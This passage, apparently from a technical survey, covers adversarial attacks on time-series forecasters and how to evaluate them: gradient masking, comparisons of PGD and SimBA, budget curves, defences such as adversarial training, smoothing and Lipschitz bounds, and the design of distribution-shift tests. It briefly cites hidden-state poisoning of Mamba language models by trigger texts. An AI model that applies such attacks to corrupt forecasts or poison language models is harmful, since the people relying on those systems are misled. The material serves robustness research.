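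A small denominator still distorts the scores. Under SimBA, TimesFM has almost the same RED on births (3.16) as on solar power (3.03). Its clean errors are 0.02 and 0.36, so its errors under attack are about 0.08 and 1.45. A births forecast that is off by 8% may still be useful, but the solar forecast is not, because predicting zero at every step would give a lower normalized MAE of exactly 1. On the cloud operations data, five of the six models have a clean error above 1, so RED there measures harm to forecasts that were already worse than predicting zero.

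A high ratio of faulted to clean error can also reflect large errors under faults, not just high accuracy on clean data. Zhao and colleagues applied structural faults to 21 models, without an attacker choosing each value. TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai had the three highest ratios and also the three highest absolute errors under faults.

Zhang and colleagues also found that readings near the forecast boundary are the most sensitive, by computing the gradient for each input step and counting how often it was among the 25 largest. Moirai, which reads its input in blocks, was sensitive at the same positions across datasets. These results are only as reliable as the gradient is for the model in question. When they lengthened the window, clean accuracy improved and the error under attack got worse, but the attacker also altered more readings, as the section on budgets explained.

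The effect of model size is less clear. Larger versions of a model tended to degrade more under PGD, but size had no consistent effect under SimBA. The 500-million-parameter version of TimesFM was an exception, scoring better than the 200-million one, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to its weak clean forecasts. Conversely, if a larger model has a lower clean error, the same absolute harm gives it a higher RED. This may also explain why short-term forecasts, which have smaller clean errors, mostly looked more fragile than long-term ones.

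The December 2025 revision by Zhang and colleagues keeps the findings on position and window length. Its abstract adds that perturbations made for one model transfer poorly to another, and that a simple form of adversarial training helps. The revised abstract no longer mentions structural sparsity and multi-task pretraining, which the first version's abstract listed as designs that might improve robustness.

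### When a weak attack looks like a robust model

Suppose the linear forecaster rounds each reading to a whole number before weighting it. The latest reading is 20.4, and the attacker may change it by 0.2. Rounding makes the output flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the reading unchanged. But if the attacker tries 20.6, the reading rounds to 21 instead of 20 and the forecast jumps by 0.6. The model is fragile but appears robust because its gradient is useless to the attacker, a problem called gradient masking.

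The results of Zhang and colleagues probably include an example of this. The table averages their RED scores over the eight datasets. The last column averages the scores from whichever attack was more damaging on each dataset.

| Model | PGD | SimBA | More damaging attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 33.1 | 2.2 | 33.1 |
| Moirai | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| TimeMoE | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| UniTS | 0.47 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
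| Chronos | not run | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| TabPFN-TS | not run | 1.35 | 1.35 |

SimBA harmed TimeMoE more than PGD did on all eight datasets. On the weather data, SimBA raised TimeMoE's error by 41%, while PGD raised it by 4%. PGD uses the model's parameters, whereas SimBA only queries the model. An attacker who knows the parameters can do everything that an attacker with queries can do, so the worst case for the first is at least as bad as for the second. PGD therefore failed to find harmful perturbations that exist. TimeMoE is the most robust of the four models tested with PGD if only the PGD results are counted, but UniTS ranks above it when the SimBA results are included.

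TimeMoE is a mixture of experts, in which a gate sends each input to a few of many small subnetworks, called experts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this gate disrupts the gradient, which fits the pattern, since a gradient doesn't reflect that a slightly larger change would send the input to a different expert. They present this as possible "implicit robustness", while noting that TimeMoE remains vulnerable to query-only attacks. Calling it robustness is hard to defend. If a query-only attack, which uses far less information about the model, does more than twice the damage of a gradient attack, then the gate has obstructed one search method without making the model safer.

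SimBA's advantage might have come from exceeding the budget, because its published formula, unlike PGD's, doesn't include a projection onto the budget. If so, SimBA should have had a similar advantage on the other models, but it beat PGD in only one of the other 24 comparisons, by 0.39 to 0.35 on Moirai and the cloud operations data.

A stronger test of TimeMoE would attack the router directly. *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts* does this for video models. It perturbs the input first to disrupt the router alone, then to disrupt the router and experts together. It criticises earlier attacks for treating the model as a single block, as the PGD attack on TimeMoE did.

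Chronos has the lowest score in the last column, but it was not tested with a gradient attack. SimBA did about 7% as much damage as PGD on TimesFM and about 14% as much on UniTS. If SimBA fell equally short on Chronos, Chronos's true score would be several times higher. An attacker with the parameters could replace the binning step with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then test the perturbation on the real model.

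The targeted attacks also suggest that the search was weak. When the target shifted only the last quarter of the forecast, PGD scored −6.2 on UniTS and −3.8 on TimeMoE, so the altered forecasts ended up much further from the target than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that local changes are hard to induce, but leaving the input unchanged would score 0, and step 5 of PGD, which keeps the best perturbation so far, would guarantee at least that on the loss being minimised. The attack may have minimised squared error while the score uses absolute error, but for a constant shift over a quarter of the forecast this mismatch can't push the score below −1. The negative scores are therefore not evidence of stability, because either the search failed badly or the table measures something different from what the attack optimised.

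### Further checks

Each check below compares two attacks on the same model. A check can show that an attack missed the worst case, but it can't prove that an attack found it.

| Change to the attack | Sign that the original attack was weak |
|---|---|
| Ten times as many steps | The error keeps rising |
| Other step sizes | The error depends strongly on the choice |
| More random restarts | Some restarts do much more damage than others |
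| Queries instead of gradients | The query-only attack does more damage |
| Perturbations made for another model | They do more damage than the direct attack |
| A different loss inside the attack | The reported error measure rises |
| A larger budget | The error falls, or stops rising early |

More steps don't help when the gradient is useless. PGD's 300 steps of 0.05 could cross thirty times the narrowest permitted range, from −0.25 to 0.25, so TimeMoE's low PGD scores are unlikely to come from a lack of steps. Step size can also matter. *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) traced an anomaly in PGD results on standardized tabular data by varying the step size. The same paper ranks attacks on tree ensembles, whose output is flat between jumps, by how much the attacks depend on gradients and how efficiently they use queries.

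Perturbations transferred from another model normally do less damage than those crafted directly against the target, as in the substitute attacks described earlier. Perturbations transfer poorly between foundation models, so a failed transfer between them is little evidence that the target is robust. If a transferred perturbation does more damage than the direct attack, that is strong evidence that the direct attack was too weak.

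Changing the attack's loss helps when the original loss is flat or favours the wrong direction. Distance from the clean forecast can have either problem. A tester who has the true outcomes can run the attack once to raise the forecast and once to lower it, then keep the result with the larger error.

The tester should choose the stronger attack separately for each window. Suppose one attack produces errors of 4 and 1 on two windows, and another produces 1 and 4. Each averages 2.5, but an attacker who uses the stronger one on each window produces an average error of 4. The last column of the table above reports the stronger attack for each dataset as a whole, so it probably understates what PGD and SimBA achieve together.

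For large budgets, real data give a lower bound on the worst-case error. If the budget allows changing today's input window into last Tuesday's, the worst-case error is at least the error from feeding the model last Tuesday's window and scoring its forecast against today's outcome. An attack that produces a smaller error has missed a perturbation available in the dataset.

Most of these checks come from work on image classifiers. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described how masked gradients had made defences look stronger than they were. They listed a query-only attack beating a gradient attack as one sign of masking. Carlini and colleagues collected such tests into general advice in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019). In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr and colleagues argued that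 a standard set of attacks isn't enough and that the tester has to design an attack for each defence.

### Steering a forecast towards a target

*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts an image-classification attack that has no sign step. The attack uses a standard optimizer to minimise the size of the perturbation plus the squared distance between forecast and target. *Fre-CW* adds a second loss that compares the frequencies of the altered series with those of the original, and the frequencies of the forecast with those of the target. The optimizer ran for up to 100 steps, and each value could change by at most 0.25 on normalized data.

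Feng and colleagues attacked two models, PatchTST (a Transformer) and DLinear, on six datasets with 96-step forecasts. The attacks tried to move each forecast toward a target, which was the true future plus 10% of its absolute value. On electricity use, PatchTST's clean forecast had a mean absolute distance of 0.247 from the target. FGSM reduced this to 0.187, PGD to 0.185 and Fre-CW to 0.154. On weather data, the same attacks reduced the distance from 0.216 to 0.196, 0.125 and 0.086 respectively. Fre-CW came closest to the target for both models on all six datasets. However, each step in the paper's PGD formula multiplies the whole limit by the raw gradient instead of its sign, so this baseline may be weaker than standard PGD.

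The choice of target also makes the attack look more harmful than it is. On one of the transformer datasets, PatchTST's clean forecast was 0.420 from the target and, in a separate test, 0.405 from the true future. Nearly all of the initial distance to the target was therefore ordinary forecast error. An attack that reduces this distance can make the forecast more accurate, and the attacker needs to know the future to run it. A target built from the model's own clean forecast avoids both problems, because the initial distance is then only the change the attacker wants.

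In the untargeted tests, no attack was strongest in every case. On the first transformer dataset, PGD raised PatchTST's MAE from 0.405 to 0.531, while Fre-CW raised it only to 0.498, although Feng and colleagues write that Fre-CW beat the baselines. On the second, Fre-CW did more damage, raising MAE to 0.552 compared with 0.514 for PGD. Testing only one of the two attacks would have understated the harm on one dataset.

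### Error against budget

A curve of error against budget shows how quickly a model's error grows as the attacker is allowed larger changes. The earlier single-reading example shows what we can miss by measuring only one point on that curve. We call the model in that example C and assume that its error follows the same two slopes at larger changes. The worst error of a second model, D, rises by 0.8 per unit of budget.

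| Budget | C, true worst case | C, PGD started at zero | D, true worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.08 |
| 0.25 | 1.06 | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| 0.5 | 1.56 | 1.10 | 1.40 |
| 0.75 | 2.06 | 1.15 | 1.60 |
| 1 | 2.56 | 1.20 | 1.80 |

C is the better model up to a budget of about 0.37 and D is better beyond it, so testing only at 0.25 would favour C and testing only at 0.5 would favour D. Averaging over the four larger budgets, as Zhang and colleagues do in their main table, also favours D, with 1.50 against 1.81. That average doesn't help someone whose attacker can only reach 0.1. With a weak attack, C would look better at every budget.

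The true curve of attack strength against perturbation budget can never fall, because every perturbation allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. In their targeted tests, Zhang and colleagues found that beyond a certain budget the forecasts stopped moving closer to the target and sometimes moved away, which they attribute to oversteering. The movement away is a fault of the search, and starting each attack from the best perturbation found at the next smaller budget, then keeping it if the search finds nothing better, would prevent it.

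The gap between two attacks also depends on the perturbation budget. Feng and colleagues found that the advantage of their frequency loss grew and then shrank as they raised the budget, because at large budgets the attack came about equally close to the target with or without it. A claim that one attack is stronger than another therefore also needs a curve of results across budgets.

The curve should cover budgets from zero to the point where both models do worse than a constant forecast. If a constant forecast has an error of 1.5, C falls behind it at a budget of 0.47 and D at about 0.63, so the curve can stop at about 0.63.

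## Judging a defence against perturbations

A defence changes the model, or checks its input, so that the error grows more slowly as the attacker's budget increases. Some defences have been shown to lower the error only under the attacks tested, while others have a proof that covers every perturbation within a stated limit. Most reduce accuracy on clean inputs, add computing time or raise false alarms, so a lower adversarial error doesn't by itself make a defence worth having.

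### Training on attacked inputs

Ordinary training searches for the weights $\theta$ with the lowest average loss on clean data. Adversarial training searches for the weights with the lowest loss after the worst permitted perturbation:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\;\max_{\delta\in S}\;\ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)$$

Developers alternate between attacking a batch of windows using the current weights and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the altered windows, keeping the true outcomes as targets. With ten-step PGD, each weight update takes about eleven gradient computations instead of one. This training does not guarantee robustness, because PGD may miss the worst perturbation.

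Adversarial training can reduce clean accuracy, as a linear forecaster shows. An attacker who may move each reading by up to $\epsilon$ can shift the forecast by $\epsilon\sum_i|w_i|$, as shown earlier, and the adversarial MAE exceeds the clean MAE by this amount. Suppose one forecaster extrapolates the trend, with weights of 1.5 and −0.5 on the last two readings and a clean MAE of 1. Another repeats the last reading and has a clean MAE of 1.2. Their adversarial errors are $1+2\epsilon$ and $1.2+\epsilon$, so adversarial training selects the second forecaster once $\epsilon$ exceeds 0.2. At $\epsilon=0.5$, choosing the second lowers the adversarial error from 2 to 1.7 but raises the clean error from 1 to 1.2.

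Adversarial training doesn't always lower clean accuracy. *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a convolutional network on PGD examples raised its accuracy under attack by 4.7% to 18.6% and its clean accuracy by 0.4%. The paper's explanation is that training data were sparse, so the attacked inputs served as extra examples.

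### Averaging over noise

Randomized smoothing works with any trained classifier. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy, and returns the most common class. If that class has probability $p_A$ and the runner-up $p_B$, no perturbation with an L2 norm below

$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can change the answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. With $\sigma=0.5$, $p_A=0.9$ and $p_B=0.1$, the radius is $0.25\,(1.28+1.28)=0.64$. With two classes the formula reduces to $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$, a result that *Quadratic Advantage with Quantum Randomized Smoothing Applied to Time-Series Analysis* (2024) credits to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter.

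The worst case for the defence is a flat boundary between the classes. For 90% of the noisy copies to land on the correct side, the boundary must be 1.28 noise standard deviations away, which is 0.64. An attacker who moves the input that far straight towards the boundary ties the vote. With any other boundary that gives the same vote, the attacker must move the input at least as far.

The radius limits the combined change across the whole window. In a window of 84 readings, a radius of 0.64 allows a change of 0.64 to one reading or 0.07 to every reading. The noise used to certify this radius has a typical norm of 4.6, so the classifier has to cope with random changes seven times as large as the deliberate ones it withstands. *Machine Learning Enhanced Laser Spectroscopy for Multi-Species Gas Detection* (2026) describes a trade-off in which more noise increases robustness but lowers standard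 accuracy. The gain in robustness is also limited. Doubling the noise to 1 doubles the radius only if $p_A$ stays at 0.9. If $p_A$ drops to 0.7 and $p_B$ rises to 0.3, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

The exact value of $p_A$ is unknown, so the tester has to estimate it from samples. If 900 of 1,000 copies vote for a class, the tester can be 99.9% confident only that $p_A$ is above about 0.87, which reduces the radius to 0.56. The classifier also has to run 1,000 times for this input. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the method's main weakness.

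### What a certificate for a forecast limits

Almost any perturbation moves a forecast slightly, so there is no class for a certificate to preserve. Yoon, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting*, smooth a forecaster that outputs a probability distribution, and limit how far that distribution can move. They measure the movement by the Wasserstein distance $W_1$, the average gap between the quantiles of the clean and the perturbed forecast. For very small perturbations, they prove that

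$$\frac{W_1}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\le\frac{1}{\sigma}\int\phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(G(r))\big)\,dr$$

where $G$ is the cumulative distribution of the smoothed forecast and $\phi$ is the normal density. If the smoothed forecast is normal with standard deviation $s$, the integral equals $s$ and the limit is $s/\sigma$. With $s=2$ and $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of norm 0.1 can move the quantiles by about 0.4 on average. A corollary covers larger perturbations, but with a less explicit constant.

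Liu, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Multivariate Time-Series Forecasting*, limit the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, for perturbations of any size:

$$\sup_r|G(r)-G_\delta(r)|\le\frac{\sqrt d}{\sigma}\lVert\delta\rVert$$

With $d=10$ series and $\sigma=0.5$, a perturbation of norm 0.05 can change the forecast probability that the series stay below given levels by at most 32 percentage points. At a norm of 0.16, the limit reaches 100 percentage points, which is useless because no two probabilities can differ by more than that.

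The distance between two forecasts' quantiles can differ greatly from the distance between their cumulative distributions. If a forecast moves all its probability from 10 to 10.01, the quantiles shift by 0.01 but the cumulative distributions differ by 1. If it moves 1% of its probability from 10 to 10,000, the distributions differ by only 0.01 but the quantiles shift by 99.9 on average. A certificate that bounds either distance does not bound the forecast's error. A forecast that misses by 5 on clean data can have an excellent certificate, and a constant forecast has a perfect one because it never changes with the input.

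Yoon and colleagues tested defences on the recurrent forecaster DeepAR and found that smoothing usually helped against moderate and strong attacks but sometimes slightly hurt against weak ones. Training on noisy inputs tended to help at every attack strength and to improve forecasts on unperturbed inputs, although it provides no provable guarantee of robustness.

Liu and colleagues let an attacker spoil the forecast of one or two series by altering other series in a group of ten. They compared smoothing, noisy training and a min-max defence, a form of adversarial training in which a second network learns which series to perturb. The table gives each defence's quantile loss (lower is better) under a deterministic attack on the traffic data and a randomized one on the electricity data.

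| | No defence | Noisy training | Smoothing | Min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, no attack | 0.228 | 0.157 | 0.153 | 0.184 |
| Traffic, limit of nine series | 0.464 | 0.406 | 0.424 | 0.197 |
| Electricity, no attack | 0.291 | 0.237 | 0.224 | 0.234 |
| Electricity, limit of one series | 0.436 | 0.592 | 0.594 | 0.494 |
| Electricity, limit of nine series | 1.032 | 0.814 | 0.892 | 0.647 |

The min-max defence is clearly the best against the widest attacks, but when one electricity series was attacked, all three defences did worse than no defence. The smoothed model was also trained on noisy inputs, so the right comparison for it is noisy training alone. Against that baseline, smoothing helped slightly on clean data and hurt under the widest attacks. The attack wasn't always strong. When the attacker could alter three electricity series instead of one, the smoothed model's loss fell from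 0.594 to 0.458, although the attacker could have done the same damage as before by leaving the other two alone.

### Limiting how far the output can move

A model is $\rho$-Lipschitz if its output never moves more than $\rho$ times as far as its input:

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le\rho\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

For the trend forecaster above, the smallest such $\rho$ in the L2 norm is $\sqrt{1.5^2+0.5^2}=1.58$, and for the forecaster that repeats the last reading it is 1. Unlike smoothing, a Lipschitz bound needs no sampling when the model runs. If $\rho=1$ and an attacker may change each of 84 readings by up to 0.05, the input moves by at most 0.46 in the L2 norm. A 12-hour forecast then shifts by at most 0.13 per hour on average, so the adversarial MAE can exceed the clean MAE by at most that amount.

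Anand and Pappas remove the nonlinear parts of Spacetime, the state space forecaster they study, so that its forecast is $Hx$ for a matrix $H$. They can then calculate the exact Lipschitz constant, which is the largest singular value of $H$. In small experiments on a noisy sine wave, the adversarial error grew with both the window and the horizon, as their bounds predicted. Enlarging the decoder's state from 2 to 6 dimensions raised the error only from 4.04 to 4.11.

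Developers often bound the Lipschitz constant of each layer in a deep network and multiply the bounds, but the product can be far above the network's true constant. Suppose one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they return the input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Forcing the product down to 1 would restrict the layers for no benefit. *LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this unnecessary restriction in state space models by passing a matrix from each layer to the next that records which directions are sensitive. If the hidden states start at zero, its bound holds for all parameter values, so developers can train the model in the usual way.

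*L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) also builds a limit into a state space model, but it limits the size of the output relative to the size of the input. This is generally a weaker property, since a small output can still change sharply between two similar inputs. The model's components also have Lipschitz bounds, and the product of these bounds limits such changes too, though just as loosely. The computation required by the most flexible version grows with the cube of the state dimension.

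### Raising an alarm

A detector raises an alarm when something looks abnormal, without changing the forecaster. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues mention one that looks for outliers in simple descriptors of the series and another that examines the model's internal representation of the input. Anand and Pappas use an autoencoder, which compresses each window to two numbers and reconstructs it, and they treat a large reconstruction error as suspicious. They also test a norm detector, which raises an alarm when the L2 norm of the forecast errors exceeds a threshold.

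Developers can set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate, and that rate holds as long as clean data behave as before. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but lets larger attacks through. The autoencoder raised four or five false alarms a month on the electricity data. If one real attack happens per year, about 98% of its alarms are false, and operators may start to ignore them. A genuine change of regime can also trigger an alarm.

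The norm detector limits the damage because, with its threshold of 400, any 12-hour forecast that passes has an MAE of at most $400/\sqrt{12}\approx115$. But the detector needs the true outcomes, so by the time it raises an alarm, someone may already have acted on the forecast.

### A forecaster trained against stealthy attacks

Anand and Pappas combine detection with adversarial training. Their attacker knows the forecaster, the detector, its threshold and the past data, and may make any change that doesn't raise the alarm rate. They set no norm limit on the change, arguing that real attackers worry about detection rather than size. Their version of PGD starts from the clean window and stops just before it would trigger the alarm. They then fine-tune Spacetime on attacked windows paired with the true targets.

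On the electricity data, fine-tuning with the autoencoder lowered the clean MAE from 48.2 to 46.4, which the paper attributes to less overfitting. Under attack, the fine-tuned model's MAE was 224.9 over 50 test windows. The paper doesn't report the original model's MAE under attack, so this experiment can't show that fine-tuning improved robustness.

The paper reports that training with the autoencoder makes a model about 10% more robust than training with a conventional limit on the input. This figure compares MAE divided by attack size, which is 0.35 for the autoencoder-trained model and 0.39 for the other. But the MAE includes a clean error of about 46, and the attack on the autoencoder-trained model was 60% larger, so the clean error adds less to that model's ratio. Subtracting the clean error first gives ratios of 0.28 and 0.27, and the advantage disappears.

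Three other datasets have complete results for the autoencoder:

| MAE | Clean, before | Clean, after | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.F. Traffic | 0.01206 | 0.01274 | 0.06922 | 0.06549 | 0.05716 | 0.05275 |
| River Flow | 10.62 | 7.35 | 12.06 | 10.10 | 1.44 | 2.75 |
| U.S. Births | 379.1 | 366.1 | 380.3 | 367.2 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

On River Flow, both errors fall, so the adversarially trained model is better with or without an attack. But clean error falls by 31% and adversarial error by only 16%, and the gap between them nearly doubles. Such a large drop in clean error suggests that the original model needed more training. If ordinary training had also reached a clean error of 7.35 and left the gap at 1.44, the adversarial error would have been 8.79, lower than adversarial training achieved. On U.S. Births, 13.0 of the 13.1 points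 of improvement under attack come from higher clean accuracy. Only S.F. Traffic shows the usual trade-off, with adversarial error about 5% lower and clean error about 6% higher.

The study's data-driven attack (DDA) casts doubt on the adversarial figures. Anand and Pappas describe the DDA attacker as having no access to the forecaster. This attacker still needs the input window, the alarm threshold and the true future values, which a live attacker would have to estimate. The attack multiplies the whole window by a single factor. If the forecaster is accurate and roughly proportional to its input, that factor is

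$$1\pm\frac{\tau-s}{\lVert y\rVert_2}$$

where $\tau$ is the threshold, $s$ a safety margin and $y$ the true future. The forecast then grows or shrinks by the same factor, and the norm of its errors ends up at about $\tau-s$, just below the alarm.

Against the norm detector, DDA raised the original model's MAE on S.F. Traffic to 0.2607, while PGD raised it to 0.0692. The PGD attacker knows more and could have done the same as DDA, so PGD did at most about a quarter of the possible damage, provided that DDA stayed below the detector's threshold. PGD reached 0.0692 against both detectors, which suggests that it used all its steps before reaching either threshold. On U.S. Births, PGD barely changed the error (379.5), while DDA raised it to 922.4.

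The River Flow figures are harder to interpret. Anand and Pappas don't explain why PGD's MAE of 8.89 is below the clean MAE of 10.62. DDA's MAE of 12.43 is above the alarm threshold of 10. A window's MAE can never exceed the norm of its errors, so either some attacked windows set off the alarm or the two numbers are in different units.

All the gains from training in the table are measured against PGD, because Anand and Pappas report DDA results only for the original models. DDA might not get past the autoencoder, so those results don't carry over directly to the defended models. Still, PGD is too weak an attack for results against it to establish a 5% improvement.

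### State space models trained on attacked images

An earlier study, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024), tested five models on image classification, feeding them each image as a sequence of pixels, 1,024 steps long for the CIFAR-10 photographs. The attacks were ten-step PGD and AutoAttack, which combines four attacks, one of them based only on queries. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 in per cent, and the last three columns are for models trained on PGD examples.

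| Model | Clean, ordinary training | Clean | Under PGD | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 78.8 | 64.7 | 36.2 | 30.9 |
| DSS | 76.0 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 31.7 |
| S5 | 70.3 | 53.9 | 31.5 | 28.9 |
| Mega | 79.1 | 72.5 | 40.5 | 25.8 |
| Mamba | 72.6 | 58.7 | 36.0 | 33.1 |

Every model lost clean accuracy, from 7 points for Mega to 16 for S5. Qi and colleagues conclude that attention, which only Mega has, gives the best trade-off. Mega leads under PGD but comes last under AutoAttack, where Mamba leads. With TRADES, a training method that penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked inputs, Mega leads under both attacks. The benefit of attention therefore depends on the training method.

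They also found that Mega overfitted to its training attacks. Its accuracy under PGD fell from 40.5% to 30.7% by the end of training, but its accuracy under AutoAttack fell only from 25.8% to 25.3%, so Mega may never have had much of the robustness it appeared to lose. They chose each model's best checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, which inflates these scores.

On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, S4 trained on PGD examples scored 99.9% under PGD, 53.3% on clean images and 0.3% under AutoAttack. A model's worst-case accuracy can't exceed its clean accuracy, because the attacker can leave the input unchanged. S4 had learned to use the PGD perturbations to classify images instead of becoming robust to them. When trained with TRADES instead, it scored 89.0% under AutoAttack.

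The study's theory has had some influence, and Anand and Pappas repeat its warning that errors may explode in input-dependent models like Mamba. The argument is that the weight on the input becomes infinite as the model's step size $\Delta$ approaches 0. For a state with one dimension and parameters $a$ and $b$, this weight is

$$\frac{e^{a\Delta}-1}{a\Delta}\,\Delta b$$

The fraction approaches 1, so the weight actually shrinks to 0. The measurements are better evidence. After TRADES training, the difference between clean and attacked features grew more than fortyfold across Mamba's state space layers, far more than in the other models.

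Later work has found weaknesses in Mamba outside image classification. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Mambas Selective Gate in Financial Markets* (2026), an FGSM attack with a perturbation limit of 0.1 multiplied Mamba's MSE by 17 and a Transformer's by 1.9. The paper doesn't rank the two models, because neither could usefully predict returns. *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (2026) reports that short trigger texts can overwrite Mamba's hidden state and severely impair its retrieval of information from long texts, but don't affect Transformers in the same way.

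### Attacks adapted to the defence

An attack designed for the original model may fail against the defended one only because it ignores the defence. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed with full knowledge of the finished defence and restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need to test it with a new adaptive attack.

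How the attacker adapts depends on the defence. Against smoothing, they average the gradient over many noisy copies of the input, because the gradient from one copy can be misleading. Against a detector, they include the alarm threshold in the budget, as Anand and Pappas do. Against adversarial training, they try losses, step sizes and query-only methods that the training didn't use, partly to rule out gradient masking.

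A defence can fail even if its developers tested it with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes how to break thirteen published defences whose developers had already attempted such attacks. No single strategy worked on all thirteen, and the paper concludes that designing adaptive attacks can't be automated. *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (Yao, Bielik and colleagues, 2021) automates part of the work by searching through combinations of known attack components. On 10 of 24 defences, the search found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others it did about as well or slightly better. Such a search is a useful minimum test, but it can't invent a new component when breaking a defence requires one.

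### The comparison a defence must pass

Evaluators should test the defended and undefended models under the same threat model, computing a new attack on each, by different methods if necessary. If the defence includes a detector, they should run the same attacks on the undefended pipeline without the detector, and count false alarms against the defence.

The undefended model also needs as much tuning as the defended one. If the defence involves fine-tuning, the undefended model should get the same number of extra updates on clean data and the same search over settings. Yoon and colleagues often got better forecasts from noise alone, so a third model, trained with random noise of similar size added to its inputs, would show whether using the attack during training adds anything.

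Reporting clean and adversarial error side by side lets users judge whether the trade-off suits them. On S.F. Traffic, adversarial training raises the error on clean windows by 0.00068 and lowers the error on attacked windows by 0.00373. If these figures are accurate, adversarial training lowers the average error only when more than 15% of windows are attacked.

Finally, developers should train each model several times from different random starts. Suppose the adversarial error varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4%. The difference between two single runs then has a standard error of 5.7%, so the 5% gain on S.F. Traffic could easily be due to chance. Averaging five runs of each model reduces the standard error to 2.5%, so a 5% gain would be about twice the standard error.

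## Building a test for distribution shift

Unlike an attack, a test for distribution shift needs data from a different process. The tester has to find or construct these data and keep them out of the model's training. Keeping them out is harder with time series than with most other data.

### Kinds of shift

Suppose a town's electricity demand on day $t$, in megawatts, is

$$y_t = 100 + b_t h_t + \varepsilon_t$$

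where $h_t$ is how many degrees the day is colder than 16 °C and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. In the training years, $b_t$ is always 2 and $h_t$ never exceeds 15. The model predicts demand from the temperature.

The training distribution is a product of two factors, $P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x)$, and either can change. Wu and colleagues call a change in the first factor alone covariate shift and a change in the second concept shift:

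$$\text{covariate shift:}\quad Q(x)\neq P(x),\quad Q(y\mid x)=P(y\mid x)$$

$$\text{concept shift:}\quad Q(y\mid x)\neq P(y\mid x)$$

A cold snap with $h_t=25$ is a covariate shift. The training data include no such day, but the rule still holds, so demand averages 150. A linear model that has learned the rule predicts this correctly. A decision tree predicts averages of past outcomes, so its forecast stays near 130, about 20 too low.

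If households replace their gas boilers with heat pumps and $b_t$ rises to 3, this is a concept shift. Demand at $h_t=10$ now averages 130, but a model that learned the old rule perfectly still predicts 120, and more data from the old years wouldn't reduce that error.

The same event can be either kind of shift, depending on the model's inputs. For a model that receives only the date, the cold snap is a concept shift because it changes the expected demand on a given date. For a forecaster that takes past demand as input, the heat pumps change both factors because the higher demand soon fills the input window.

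Gradual drift and abrupt break describe the timing of a shift. If the heat pumps arrive over 1,000 days from day $\tau$, or all at once, then

$$\text{gradual:}\quad b_t = 2+\frac{t-\tau}{1000}\ \ (\tau\le t\le\tau+1000) \qquad\qquad \text{abrupt:}\quad b_t=\begin{cases}2 & t<\tau\\ 3 & t\ge\tau\end{cases}$$

On days with $h_t=10$, the old model is off by 0.5 on average over the first 100 days of the drift, and by 10 after the break. Both changes end in the same place, but a test that stops after 100 days would show almost nothing wrong under the drift.

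A large change in the inputs isn't always harmful. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, found that three common measures of a shift's size didn't reliably predict how much two foundation models' error rose.

### Inputs longer than any in training

Sequence models can also receive inputs longer than any they were trained on. This is a covariate shift in length, and it can cause errors even if every reading looks ordinary.

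Take a recurrent model trained on windows of 84 hours, with a hidden state that follows $s_{k+1}=0.99\,s_k+x_k$. If the load is constant at 1, the state after $n$ hours is

$$s_n=\frac{1-0.99^n}{1-0.99}$$

This gives 57 after 84 hours and 97 after two weeks. At two weeks, the layers that turn the state into a forecast receive a value 70% larger than any this load produced in training, and training did not determine how they respond to it.

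Attention has a different problem. Suppose one reading in the window matters, and its score is 5 higher than the score of each of the others. Its weight among $n$ readings is

$$\frac{e^5}{e^5+n-1}$$

which is 64% for 84 readings and 31% for 336. The irrelevant readings gain weight simply because there are more of them. A Transformer that learned a separate vector for each position fares worse still, because it has no vector for position 85.

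One test for this is to have the model forecast the same hours from 84, 168 and 336 hours of history. A longer history also contains more information, so the comparison needs a second model trained on 336-hour windows. If the second model does better with 336 hours of history and the first does worse, length is the likely cause of the first model's decline.

### Four ways to build a test

For the electricity example, the four designs could look like this.

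| Design | Train on | Test on |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | 2020 to 2023 | 2024 and 2025 |
| Held-out source | 80 towns | 20 other towns |
| Re-split of existing data | All but the coldest 15% of days | The coldest 15% of days |
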